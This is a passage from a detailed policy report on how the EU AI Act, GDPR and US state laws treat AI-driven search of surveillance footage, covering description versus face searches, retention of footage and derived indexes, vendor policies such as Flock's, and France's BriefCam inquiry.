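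None of these bans covers a search by clothing, whether on live or recorded video.

### Clothes, crime scenes and reference databases

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give the most detailed official account of how the definitions apply to video. Under the draft, software doesn't use biometric data when it follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket, looks for a logo on clothing, or finds a car by its plate, make, shape or colour.

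In another example, police use video analytics to track a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline". The Commission does not classify this as biometric, provided the software works "without extracting or matching biometric features". *Biometrics*, a page on the Commission's website about the Act, repeats the example in the same words.

The draft also does not count some comparisons of faces as remote biometric identification. Police may gather footage from a crime scene and use software to group the people and objects in it to work out what happened, which may involve faces, tattoos and birthmarks. This is excluded if police use only material directly linked to the crime scene and match nobody against outside databases. The Commission reasons that the work comes before anyone tries to establish who the people are, and that the set of material is closed.

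The detective's footage from the alley on the evening of the burglary would clearly qualify. A month of video from 280 cameras probably would not, because most of it shows people who were never near the alley. The Commission sets no limit on area or time, so a police force could stretch the meaning of "direct link" somewhat.

A comparison falls outside this closed set when it involves a reference database, which can be much smaller than a national collection of police photographs. According to the Commission, a template made from a single picture of a suspect could count as the database when police compare it with footage. In its example, a witness supplies a video showing a kidnapper's face, and police look for the same face on cameras along the escape route. This is remote biometric identification even though the database holds only one person, whose name is unknown.

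### The list for police

Point 6 of Annex III covers systems that police use, or that others use on their behalf. It lists five high-risk uses: assessing whether someone may become a victim of crime, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing whether someone may offend, and profiling people during an investigation. A private firm acts on the police's behalf if they ask it for help in a specific case. If an organisation like Project NOLA operated in France, point 6 would cover its search only if the police had requested it and it was for one of the five uses.

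Two passages in the draft support different conclusions about description searches. In its discussion of evidence, the Commission puts search "in its various forms" outside the list, expressly including semantic retrieval from video, which means search by meaning. Finding a clip is different from judging whether it is genuine. The sentence excluding search refers to point 6 as a whole, although the passage around it concerns only the reliability of evidence.

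But the Commission's examples of profiling include systems that help identify potential suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* page also lists these systems as high-risk. The detective's search uses a witness's description to look for a suspect.

The two can probably be reconciled through the definition of profiling, which the Act takes from data-protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as behaviour, reliability or movements. The Commission says that it must include some prediction, assessment or judgement, and that sorting people by age, sex and height is not necessarily profiling. Listing clips of men in red jackets does not evaluate anyone, but a system that combined the witness's description with arrest records and home addresses to return three likely burglars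 would be profiling. Flock's OS Investigate, with its "workups" on people arrested more than once, would be close to profiling if a European police force used it.

Plate readers that look for particular vehicles fall outside point 6, but the Commission warns that later use of the data could create risks, such as by letting police reconstruct people's travel patterns.

### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

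A system on the Annex III list is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts one that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The Act's preamble lists indexing and searching as examples of preparatory work, so a vendor of footage search would naturally rely on the last exemption.

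The exemption for narrow procedural tasks probably doesn't cover footage search, because the search ranks every track in the archive and the Commission says that software that scores or ranks material goes beyond such a task. The exemption for preparatory tasks requires the output to be a general input to someone's assessment, not a specific recommendation. A page of clips for an officer to check may qualify, but marking one of them with a green "Confirmed" badge, as NVIDIA's critic does, looks more like an evaluation.

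A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. A vendor also can't qualify for it by requiring a person to review the results, because human review doesn't change what the system is for. If several modules work together towards a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system. This matters for products in which an agent runs a description search, looks up a number plate and then queries arrest records.

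Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt from the high-risk rules. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the reasons and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Police systems are registered in a section of the database that the public can't read.

### Five queries

The same search box can produce very different classifications, depending on what an operator puts into it:

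| Query | Does it use biometric data? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Man in a red jacket" | Not for the jacket, perhaps for "man" | Not high-risk, unless the system also profiles people |
| A photograph of a face | Yes | High-risk if software compares it with a reference database |
| "Women wearing headscarves" | Not for the headscarf, perhaps for "women" | Probably not high-risk |
| "Person acting aggressively" | Yes, if software judges posture, movement or expression | High-risk as emotion recognition |
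| A described person followed across a city, then named from police records | Yes, at the latest when police look for a name | High-risk at that stage, and possibly throughout |

In a search for a man in a red jacket, the jacket is clothing, so it falls outside the definition of biometric data. "Man" is less clear, because the software may work out someone's sex from their face or build, which would be biometric categorisation. Even then the search is not high-risk, since sex is not one of the sensitive characteristics. That settles the classification for a shop. A police search also raises the question of profiling, but a plain list of matching clips should not count as profiling. The same reasoning applies if the witness remembers a slim woman in her mid-thirties with dark hair and brown eyes. The Commission uses almost this example, and says that searching for her by such features may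 be biometric categorisation but is not remote biometric identification.

If a shop camera caught the burglar's face and the detective compares it with police records to identify him, the search is post remote biometric identification, which is high-risk under point 1(a). The Commission classifies the search the same way when a camera on private property filmed the burglar, because the high-risk rule isn't limited to public places. If the detective only groups the faces in the footage from the alley, the search stays within the closed set. Article 5 bans using live street cameras to look for the face.

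The search for "women wearing headscarves" doesn't get the strictest treatment of the five, though most people would probably expect it to. The Commission excludes clothes and accessories from biometric categorisation, and it specifically mentions scarves and crosses. An operator who infers religion from a headscarf is therefore not inferring it from biometric data, so the ban in Article 5(1)(g) doesn't apply. The word "women" adds only a category that the Act doesn't treat as sensitive.

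If the operator typed "Arab women" and the software selected people by their faces, it would be using biometric data to infer ethnic origin, which is high-risk. Using it to infer race would be banned, unless police were filtering images they had lawfully acquired. The Commission places race under the ban and ethnic origin on the high-risk list, but a model trained on captions is unlikely to distinguish the two. A search for headscarves must still comply with other laws, including those on discrimination and on data that reveal religion.

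**"Person acting aggressively".** The Commission classes body cameras as emotion recognition if they flag an "aggressive posture" from gait, movement and facial analysis, because they infer anger from physical cues. It does not count software that detects unusual movements such as running, raised arms or a fighting stance. A search for "man with raised fists" could therefore be unregulated and one for "angry man" high-risk, although both might return the same clip. The Act's preamble supports this distinction, since it says that detecting obvious gestures is not emotion recognition unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

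Users can type a search for angry people even if the vendor never intended its product to judge moods. In that case, the vendor has a good argument that the product isn't high-risk, and a customer who regularly uses it to judge moods may become the provider. An employer who searched office footage for angry staff would break Article 5(1)(f), whatever the vendor intended. The Commission seriously doubts the science behind emotion recognition because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

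The last query combines several operations. Finding the man from a typed description is not biometric identification, and the Commission says the same of following him from camera to camera by his jacket and outline. Taking a clear picture of his face from one of the clips and comparing it with police photographs is high-risk. If one product carries out all of these steps, its provider must treat the whole product as a high-risk system. If the force buys the clothing search and the face search from different companies and uses them separately, only the face search is high-risk.

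By then, the police would have a month of the man's movements, and the Act would have imposed no duties on them beyond those for ordinary software. The Act regulates only the step of finding his name, which takes seconds.

### Is an embedding biometric data?

When the detective clicks on the right man and asks for every similar track, the software compares his embedding with the others in the index. If that embedding is biometric data, much of the classification above changes, but the Commission's chapter on biometrics doesn't discuss embeddings.

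The case for treating an embedding as biometric data starts from the Act's definition. An embedding results from technical processing, and one made from a picture of a person reflects their body as well as their clothes. The Act doesn't require the data to be unique to that person. The Commission describes biometric templates as mathematical representations of a person's salient features, which would also fairly describe an embedding of a cropped image. It counts height, frame, hair colour and gait among the features that can identify someone in combination. Some models are also trained with identity labels, which rewards them for recognising whatever stays the same when a person's clothes change.

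A vendor can counter with the example of the suspect whom police track by clothing and outline. An embedding mixes everything in the picture, and no part of it is a measurement of height or stride. If the match depends mostly on clothes, the search is closer to following a red scarf than to matching a fingerprint. The Axis index also takes one still image from each track, which can't record how someone walks, though an index of video clips might.

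The Commission requires that the software not extract or match biometric features, but whether an embedding does so is disputed. A tester could help answer this by filming 100 people on Monday and again on Friday in completely different clothes, then using each Monday embedding to search the Friday ones. Guessing would rank the right person first about once in 100 searches. If the software ranked the right person first 30 times, clothes could not explain it, and the embeddings must hold something about the body, hair or face. If a vendor's product did no better than guessing, publishing that result would be a much better argument than calling its embeddings abstract.

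Whether an embedding of a person's image is biometric data matters for searches from a picture, but not for typed queries. A query such as "man in a red jacket" produces an embedding of words, so the search doesn't compare anyone's biometric data. A search from a picture of a particular man compares his embedding with those of people in the footage. If these embeddings are biometric, the search appears to be remote biometric identification with a reference database of one person, because the Commission includes tracking a person and doesn't require their legal name. The provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, and police using the search to find a suspect would need authorisation. If police ran this search continuously on live cameras, they would be using real-time identification, which Article 5 bans in burglary investigations.

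The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes about the guidelines in general. Until a case reaches the court, a cautious police force would treat searches from a person's image as biometric, but not searches from words.

### When police need authorisation

Article 26(10) applies to police who use post remote biometric identification. To search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, they need permission from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They must ask beforehand, or without undue delay and no later than 48 hours after they start. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use, though they may keep the original video if they obtained it lawfully.

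Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. The Commission expects the police to consider whose face they are searching for, which period and area the search covers, and whether a less intrusive method would find the person.

The Act does not require authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts. The Commission treats a search as initial identification when police are trying to find out who someone is, as when the detective compares the burglar's face with police records, and as a targeted search when they are trying to find out where a suspect is. Once the comparison has produced a likely name, the detective needs authorisation to run that man's face through footage from around the city to find out where he went. Police also need it to confirm, for use in court, that a known suspect appears in a recording.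 They don't need it to look for missing people or victims.

One of the Commission's own examples fits badly with this. In it, police ask an airport to search its cameras for a wanted person, using pictures from social media. The Commission counts the airport's first search as initial identification, although the police are asking where the person is, and excludes only later searches. On that reading, police could search many camera systems without permission, as long as each search was the first of its kind.

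Article 26(10) also forbids police from using post identification in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a proceeding, a threat or a missing person. The Commission's examples include running face recognition on everyone who appears in city-centre footage over a weekend, or on everyone in a square after a demonstration. Police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone. They must record each use in the case file and send annual reports to the authorities that supervise AI and data protection. Member states may pass stricter laws.

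A police officer who searches footage of a demonstration for "person in a black hoodie with a red backpack" does not need permission under Article 26(10), which applies only to biometric identification.

### National security

Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. An EU country's intelligence service could therefore search traffic cameras for people by behaviour, face or gait, and neither the Act's duties nor the bans in Article 5 would apply.

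The Act's national security exclusion applies only when a system is sold or used exclusively for that purpose. If a vendor sells the same system to the police and to an intelligence service, the Commission says the vendor must treat it as high-risk when it falls within one of the listed uses. The police have the deployer's duties, but the intelligence service does not. If an intelligence service investigates crimes for the police, the Act applies to that work.

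### Which rules apply now

The bans described above have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for everything on the Annex III list. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26's authorisation rule and its rule against untargeted searches. The Act will take full effect in 2028, when the rules for AI in regulated products start to apply, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

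The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after December 2027, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that installs a face search in 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three more years before Article 26(10) required authorisation. The grace period also covers further copies of the same model, so a vendor can keep selling it. A cloud service that often replaces its models may lose the grace period sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change.

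The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The guidelines were also late. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026, and more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

The guidelines are still a draft, as the European Commission warns in the companion volume, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, but national authorities are likely to start from them, so a vendor that departs from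 them will need to document good reasons.

### Objections to where the lines fall

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, campaigned during the Act's negotiation for a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places, in both live and recorded video. Police can identify the same protesters by searching a recording the next day as by scanning the crowd live. The EU's data-protection authorities had gone further in 2021, calling for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait and other human features in publicly accessible spaces. Legislators banned only live use by police, with exceptions, and wrote the authorisation rule for the rest.

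In 2023, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations also objected to the exemptions in Article 6(3), calling them a loophole because the companies that benefit decide whether they qualify. The Commission's draft partly addresses this complaint by interpreting the exemptions narrowly and denying them to any system that profiles people. Providers still make that decision, and the 2026 amendments reduced the information they must register.

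Those objections mostly concern faces and self-assessment. A search for "women wearing headscarves" raises a different objection, because the software can in effect list people by religion without using biometric data.

The Commission defends the short list of high-risk uses as a way to direct the rules at significant risks while sparing most software the cost of compliance. Identification from a distance is on the list because errors can lead to discrimination, and because people who feel watched may stop speaking or gathering freely. The risk of errors justifies some difference in treatment, since a face match with a name attached can lead straight to an arrest, whereas police with a clip of someone in a red jacket still have to find out who it is. If every clothing search were high-risk, a shop would also have to buy a certified system to look for a thief in its own recordings.

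The argument about feeling watched applies equally to clothing searches. A protester can't know whether the software on a camera follows faces or jackets, so has the same reason to stay at home. The Commission could respond without a new statute, because Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III in the areas already listed, including law enforcement, if they pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there.

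## How long footage and its index may be kept

A retention period is the time an owner keeps footage or the data made from it. It limits every search of an archive, because no search can find a recording that no longer exists. The limit applies equally to searches for a face and for a red jacket, which the EU AI Act treats very differently.

Operators can now search footage with software instead of watching it, so each extra day of footage an owner keeps gives them another full day of everyone's recorded movements to search.

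Text search can cover stored footage recorded before the owner bought the search tool. If a city kept video for three years and added text search in December 2026, its police could search back to December 2023.

The table shows what a shorter retention period removes for the city with 500 cameras and 2,000 tracks per camera per day. It uses the 0.1% false positive rate assumed earlier and assumes each clip takes five seconds to check.

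| | 3 days | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of video | 36,000 | 84,000 | 360,000 |
| Tracks to search | 3 million | 7 million | 30 million |
| Wrong clips per search | about 3,000 | about 7,000 | about 30,000 |
| Time to check them | 4 hours | 10 hours | 42 hours |
| Most sightings of the window cleaner | 36 | 60 | 240 |
| Chance that the archive includes the burglary | 10% | 23% | 100% |

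The last row assumes that the burglary could have happened on any of the past 30 evenings. Cutting retention from 30 days to seven removes three quarters of the window cleaner's sightings, but it also removes the record of the burglary about three times in four. If the burglary happened yesterday, the detective would still have that record.

A short retention period doesn't limit live alerts, because a system can check each picture against a standing query or a list of stolen cars and delete it a minute later.

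### Europe and the 72-hour marker

The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no number of days. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its 2020 guidelines on video devices that camera owners should in most cases erase footage after a few days, ideally automatically. It adds that the longer they keep footage, especially beyond 72 hours, the more they have to justify it. In the Board's example, a small shopkeeper would normally notice vandalism the same day and so needs to keep footage for only 24 hours, or longer if the shop closes for a weekend or a holiday.

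The 72 hours are therefore a point at which an owner needs better reasons, and many owners have them. National laws set the firmer limits:

- **Spain** gives camera owners one month. If a recording shows an offence against people or property, the owner must give it to the authorities within 72 hours of learning that it exists.
- **France** also sets a maximum of one month for authorised cameras in public places, outside criminal investigations, and the authorisation can specify less.
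- **Italy** gives municipalities seven days for cameras they use for urban security, unless they have a special need to keep the footage longer.

The detective's month of video could be kept in Madrid or Paris, but in Milan the municipal footage normally couldn't be kept that long. A separate 2016 EU directive covers police forces' own recordings. It requires each country to set time limits for erasing the data or for reviewing whether police still need it, but leaves the length of those limits to national law.

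The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets no minimum or maximum retention period in its guidance on video surveillance. The owner has to choose a period that fits the purpose of the cameras and can't just keep footage until the disk is full. National standards let police forces keep records from plate readers for up to 12 months.

Text search complicates a test based on how long it is necessary to keep footage. An owner could argue that old footage is now worth keeping because people can find things in it. But part of the argument for keeping footage for a month was that staff needed time to review it, and a search that takes seconds removes that reason. The argument for shorter retention seems stronger to the extent that the purpose of the footage hasn't changed. A shop that keeps video to catch thieves, for example, still notices most thefts within a day or two.

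### American limits, from three minutes to five years

No general federal law limits how long American police may keep camera footage. The states have concentrated on plate readers, and 22 of them have no statute even on those, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026), a privacy website's guide. Its compilers checked most of the laws it lists against the statutes in November. Where a state does set a limit, it varies enormously:

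| State | Limit on ordinary plate data | Does it cover street video of people? |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | No |
| Connecticut, Virginia | 21 days | No |
| California | 60 days, for the Highway Patrol only | No |
| North Carolina | 90 days | No |
| Arkansas | 150 days, or 60 for private landowners and businesses | No |
| Georgia | 30 months | Probably not |
| Colorado | 3 years | Yes |
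| Alabama | 5 years | No |

The guide's Alabama figure comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures' summary of the state's administrative rules and was not checked against the rules themselves.

According to EFF's summary of the law, New Hampshire police may use plate readers only under listed conditions and must purge a plate within three minutes unless it leads to something such as an arrest. Another New Hampshire statute bars the state and its towns from "surveillance" on public roads. It defines this as using a camera or other device to work out who owns a vehicle or who is in it, and allows it case by case in the investigation of a particular offence. The ban could therefore affect a search for the burglar's van but not a search for a man on foot.

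Colorado's law is the only one in the table that clearly covers ordinary street video, and its limit is among the longest. Government bodies must destroy recordings from fixed cameras after three years, and after the first year they may view the recordings only for reasons the law lists. The detective is therefore free to search all footage from the past 12 months, which would be 365 million tracks in the 500-camera city.

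Legislators have fought over differences of a few days. In 2025, Virginia's governor asked for a retention limit of 30 days instead of 21, and the House of Delegates refused by 47 votes to 46, according to the truckers' magazine Land Line. New York has no statute, and *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit* (Campbell, 2026) reports a campaign for a maximum of two days. CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026), published in August, describes a California bill that would have limited how long all the state's police could keep plate data. The bill failed within weeks. The legislature has failed five times to regulate Flock's cameras, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

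### Flock's cut from 30 days to seven

Where the law sets no limit, the vendor's default setting often determines how long data is kept. On 13 August 2026, Flock reduced its default for plate-reader data from 30 days to seven. Langley (2026) justified the change in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* by saying that police make over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week.

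The new default has large exceptions. Existing police customers keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them, so the default did not by itself shorten retention for the more than 4,800 agencies already connected. Businesses and neighbourhoods also keep theirs, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). Flock Safety's *Flock Evidence Policy* (2026), last updated in January, lets police customers request more than the default, up to a year, if an elected official or governing body approves.

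The August change also concerns only plate readers. The January policy applies the 30-day standard to all customer data, including video. Langley's announcement does not shorten that period for the Condor video cameras, the ones that can find a "man wearing a cowboy hat". A department could delete its pictures of cars after a week and still search a month of video for pedestrians.

Langley's figure of 90% supports a shorter default, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts searches rather than solved cases, and the remaining searches could have solved the more serious ones. It also excludes searches for a full plate, which an officer is more likely to run weeks later, after identifying a suspect and their car. Marlow quotes another Flock statement that puts the share at roughly 90% of all searches, so the company has described what it measured in two different ways.

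For cases that take longer, Flock announced Evidence Mode, which keeps selected data in separate storage. It is free for customers who adopt seven-day retention. Langley wrote that detectives can preserve "specific" data for an active investigation, which suggests that someone picks out the relevant pictures. Under the broader wording that Marlow quotes, when a search is tied to a case number, "that data is preserved". Flock will require a case code for nearly every police search by the end of 2026, so if a code alone triggered preservation, almost every police search would preserve data.

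Marlow fears that this could keep far more than evidence. At the base rates from the 500-camera city, a seven-day search for a man in a red jacket would accept about 7,000 wrong clips. If the software preserved every result, it would store pictures of thousands of people with no connection to the burglary, perhaps for years, whereas preserving only the clips that a detective marked might keep ten.

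Even so, Marlow said the shorter default might be "a step in the right direction", though the ACLU recommends 48 hours. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, told the Associated Press that the changes as a whole were "better than the opposite" (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*).

### What can outlive the video

Deleting a video file does not by itself delete the index entries that software has made from it. The index is stored in a separate database, and its entries remain unless the software removes them when the footage expires. They are so much smaller than the video that storage costs give the owner little reason to delete them.

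If a city deletes its video after seven days but keeps the index for a year, a search for "man in a red jacket" would still return cameras and times from ten months ago, without any pictures. If the detective had a recent clip of the man, the software could compare his embedding with the old ones and list where he had probably been. Nobody could check which entries were really other people, because the video would be gone. An old index is therefore worse evidence than old video, but it still describes people's movements.

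Replacing the search model can limit how long an index stays useful, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. The vendor has to process the footage again with the new model, and entries whose footage no longer exists become useless unless the vendor keeps the old model running.

Under the GDPR, storage limitation covers all personal data, including data that software computes. A thumbnail of a person clearly counts. A caption such as "man in a red jacket carries a ladder" probably does too when stored with a time and a camera, because a neighbour could work out who it was. An owner who can still run similarity searches would be unwise to treat the embeddings in the index as anonymous, though vendors might argue that they are different because nobody can read them. The GDPR test considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to single a person out, and similarity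 search is one such means. The owner could keep an hourly count of passers-by, since it describes no one in particular.

American plate-reader laws differ in how they handle derived data. Georgia's definition includes data "captured by or derived from" the system (Justia, *2019 Georgia Code*, 2019), which should cover an embedding made from a plate reader's picture of a van. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026) uses similar words. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) also includes data "inferred" from the system, which would cover a model's guess that a car belongs to a delivery driver. All three apply only to data from systems that read number plates, so none would cover an embedding of a pedestrian from an ordinary video camera. Colorado's law does apply to that camera, but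 it concerns recordings, and a court might not extend it to numbers calculated from them.

### What Flock's contracts promise

Flock Safety has changed what its contractual retention period covers several times. Its *Terms and Conditions* (2025) defined the period as the time the company stores customer data, including footage. *The Deal has been Altered Further* (van Pelt, 2026), an article by a critic on the site Have I Been Flocked, reports that a December 2025 version removed footage from that definition. The February 2026 version applied the period to footage "and the associated metadata". Van Pelt considered this an improvement but disliked nearly everything else in that version.

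For search, it matters whether an embedding counts as "associated metadata", and the quoted definition doesn't settle this. The Evidence Policy is broader, promising that Flock hard-deletes all customer data after the period and that nobody can retrieve it. An older outline of the company's systems, Flock Safety (2024), describes processed data as stored in both databases and file storage, but its paragraph on deletion mentions only file storage. That is weak evidence that anything survives, since a short summary may leave out a step.

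A city can remove the doubt by naming embeddings, thumbnails, captions and backups in the contract. It can also test deletion by having an officer carry something unusual, such as a yellow ladder, past a camera and having a colleague search for it the day after the footage should have been deleted. A result with a time but no picture would mean that the index had been kept longer than the video. No results would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the software might only be hiding expired entries, so the city should also ask the vendor how many older records its database holds.

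The February terms also gave Flock a perpetual licence to use customer data to improve its products. Stanley lists the loss of customers' control over their data among his objections to the new contract. Flock replied that a right to improve its services has to last longer than any one customer's contract, and it maintains in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update* that customers own and control their data. A perpetual licence has little effect once the data are deleted, so the clause matters mainly if the company copies footage for training before the retention period ends. A model trained on those copies doesn't ordinarily let anyone search them, but the copies still show people. Haley (2026), Flock's chief legal officer, wrote in *Building on Trust* in August that new terms clarify what the company must delete when a contract ends, but the announcement gives no number of days.

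Copies that leave the system follow other rules. Flock Safety warned customers in its 2025 terms that a third party connected to Flock at their request might keep data longer than Flock does. Under its contract with the police in Monroe, Washington, Flock deletes data on a rolling 30-day schedule, and the department must download and archive anything it wants to keep. Once a detective exports a clip to a case file, evidence rules replace the camera's retention period. In England and Wales, police must keep relevant material at least until a convicted person leaves custody, or for at least six months after conviction if the person is not sentenced to custody.

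If a detective looking for a burglar in a red jacket views clips of ten men and rejects nine, a defence lawyer may want to see those nine, since one of them could show the real burglar. Deleting the nine clips protects the men's privacy but may deprive the accused of a defence. Keeping them in the case file, where no later search of the camera archive can find them, seems a fair compromise.

### Keeping everything or freezing what matters

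Investigators want footage kept for a long time because some crimes come to light late. A family may return from three weeks' holiday to a burgled house. Victims of sexual assault often wait months before they report it, and a walker may find a body in spring that someone hid in autumn. In each case, police don't know which footage they need until after a short retention period has ended. Records of past searches are a poor measure of this loss, because officers don't search for footage they know has been deleted.

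In the Brown University investigation, police searched a 30-day archive that held 14 sightings of the gunman's car. A seven-day archive would probably have dropped the earliest of them. But the police mainly needed one clear picture of the plate, and the car had also been near the university around the time of the shooting. The longer archive gave them more of the car's movements but may not have been essential to finding its driver.

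Cold cases do little to support the argument usually made from them, that footage should be kept for 30 days rather than seven. If DNA identifies a suspect after eight years, the footage would already have been deleted under either period. Only an archive lasting many years would help, and it would hold every passer-by's movements for all that time. Crimes reported between the second and fourth week are better examples for supporters of a 30-day period.

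The alternative is to delete early by default and preserve particular footage when someone asks. American law has long had a similar rule for phone and internet records. Police can require a provider to hold existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request once. Under the ACLU's model bill, a written, sworn request from police would preserve plate data while they applied to a judge.

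According to a Flock Safety guide to data requests, preservation often starts within hours. It can also be narrow. A detective who learns of the burglary on the fifth day could preserve two hours from the ten nearest cameras, about 1,670 of the seven million tracks in a week's archive. The detective could decide later what to search for, and the other tracks would expire on schedule.

A freeze can save only what still exists, so it doesn't help the family on holiday. Some departments try to cover both situations. City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* describes automatic deletion after 30 days unless officers preserve data for a legitimate investigation. A shorter period with the same exception would lose the footage needed for some late reports. A police force could find out how many from its own files by recording, for every case in the past year that relied on footage,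 how old the footage was when an officer first asked for it. If nearly all the requests came within ten days, a 30-day archive would be hard to justify. If a fifth of the burglary requests came later, the case for seven days would look much weaker.

Suspects may need old footage as much as the police do. If a detective first questions a man three weeks after a burglary, the petrol station whose video could support his alibi may already have deleted it. In the EU, Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person ask a camera owner to keep data that the owner no longer needs but the person needs for a legal claim. An American suspect generally needs a lawyer to send a demand or a subpoena before the footage is deleted, which is impossible until the suspect learns of the suspicion. A preservation system that only police can use would save the clips that incriminate a suspect but not those that clear him.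 A preservation request should therefore cover all footage from the chosen cameras and hours, and the defence should be able to make one too.

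## Limiting what a search may be for

A retention period limits how much footage an officer can search, but not the officer's reasons for searching it. A week of video that a city keeps to investigate burglaries can also show who attended a union meeting. European data law addresses this through purpose limitation, which bars an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. American police departments rely more on settings in the vendor's software.

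### One purpose for the camera, another for each query

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what to consider when the owner of footage wants to reuse it for a new purpose without consent or a law that allows it, including the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which the footage was collected, and the consequences for the people filmed. If a shop installs cameras to prevent theft, searching the footage for a man who ran past with a neighbour's television is close to that purpose. Using it to time the shop assistants' breaks is much further from it and could lead to someone losing their job.

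A separate law, *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers police who investigate crimes. Its Article 4 repeats the ban on incompatible use but lets police use data from one police purpose for another if the law authorises them to process data for the new purpose and the processing is necessary and proportionate to it. Article 9 lets them use the data for something other than policing only where EU or national law authorises it. A force could therefore reuse burglary footage in a murder inquiry fairly easily, but would need a specific law before using it to check who was claiming a housing benefit.

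Legal scholars disagree about how well purpose limitation works for software that searches large collections. De Hert and Sajfert (2021), in *The Fundamental Right to Personal Data Protection in Criminal Investigations and Proceedings*, accept that policing with such software endangers the principle, but they still think the directive strikes a fragile balance between privacy and security.

Authorities usually examine a camera's purpose once, before it records anything. In France, an application to install cameras must include a report on the project's purposes and techniques, given the risk of assault or theft at the site, according to a summary of the rules by the country's data-protection regulator, CNIL (2024). Authorities can't review typed searches this way, because an operator chooses a new purpose with every query. The operator can search for "man carrying a ladder" or "people handing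 out leaflets" on cameras that were approved to prevent assault and theft.

Somebody therefore has to judge whether each search is necessary and proportionate. Article 4(4) of the directive also requires the police force to show that it followed the rules, which it can hardly do without a record of why each officer searched.

The owner has to justify the index separately from any search. The software makes an embedding of every passer-by before anyone searches, so that justification has to rest on searches that may never happen.

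### BriefCam in France

BriefCam, the product whose menus could filter a street scene to show only red cars, became the main French test of these rules. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that French police had used it since 2015. In *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police*, an inspection report for the interior minister, Cornet and Baudry (2024) summarise the most serious allegation, that police had actively used face recognition for eight years without oversight or a request from a judge.

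CNIL questioned the ministry in writing and inspected two investigative services. Its findings are in *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024). The regulator accepted that police may use software to search recordings if they treat it as *logiciel de rapprochement judiciaire* (judicial matching software), a type of investigative tool that French law already regulates. Before using such a tool, the police must send CNIL a commitment to follow the rules, with an assessment of the risks to people's rights. They may use it only within a judicial investigation. The magistrate in charge must authorise it for each case, and the case file must mention the authorisation and the use. When the case closes, a report on how police used the data must go into the file.

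The national police had used BriefCam products since 2015 but did not send their commitment until December 2023, eight years late. A gendarmerie intelligence service began using them in 2018 and sent its commitment in October 2024. Ministry lawyers had decided only in January 2023 that video analysis belonged in this category. Because the ministry had not thought the other rules applied, CNIL inferred that investigators had probably not followed them properly either, including the rule on authorisation by a magistrate. The inference is reasonable, but CNIL did not count the cases that lacked an authorisation.

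BriefCam had also added face recognition in a 2022 update that the ministry never asked for. The gendarmerie service told inspectors it had used the feature once, during the riots of summer 2023. It said the feature was closer to a search for similar appearance, because it accepted a photograph of someone's back. CNIL relied on an internal document that pointed to face recognition and ruled the use illegal. A single use is far less than the eight years of active use that Disclose alleged, but the service had removed its BriefCam equipment two months before the inspectors arrived, so they could not examine it.

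CNIL gave the ministry two months to send the missing documents and to prevent anyone from using face recognition. It suggested that an administrator switch the feature off, with an automatic alert if anyone switched it back on. BriefCam had by then announced a version of the software without the feature, and CNIL preferred that option.

The ministry's view was more favourable to the police. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it noted that CNIL had acknowledged receipt of a commitment on 15 December 2023 and argued that this acknowledgement brought BriefCam into line with the law. The gendarmerie had suspended its use of BriefCam a month earlier.

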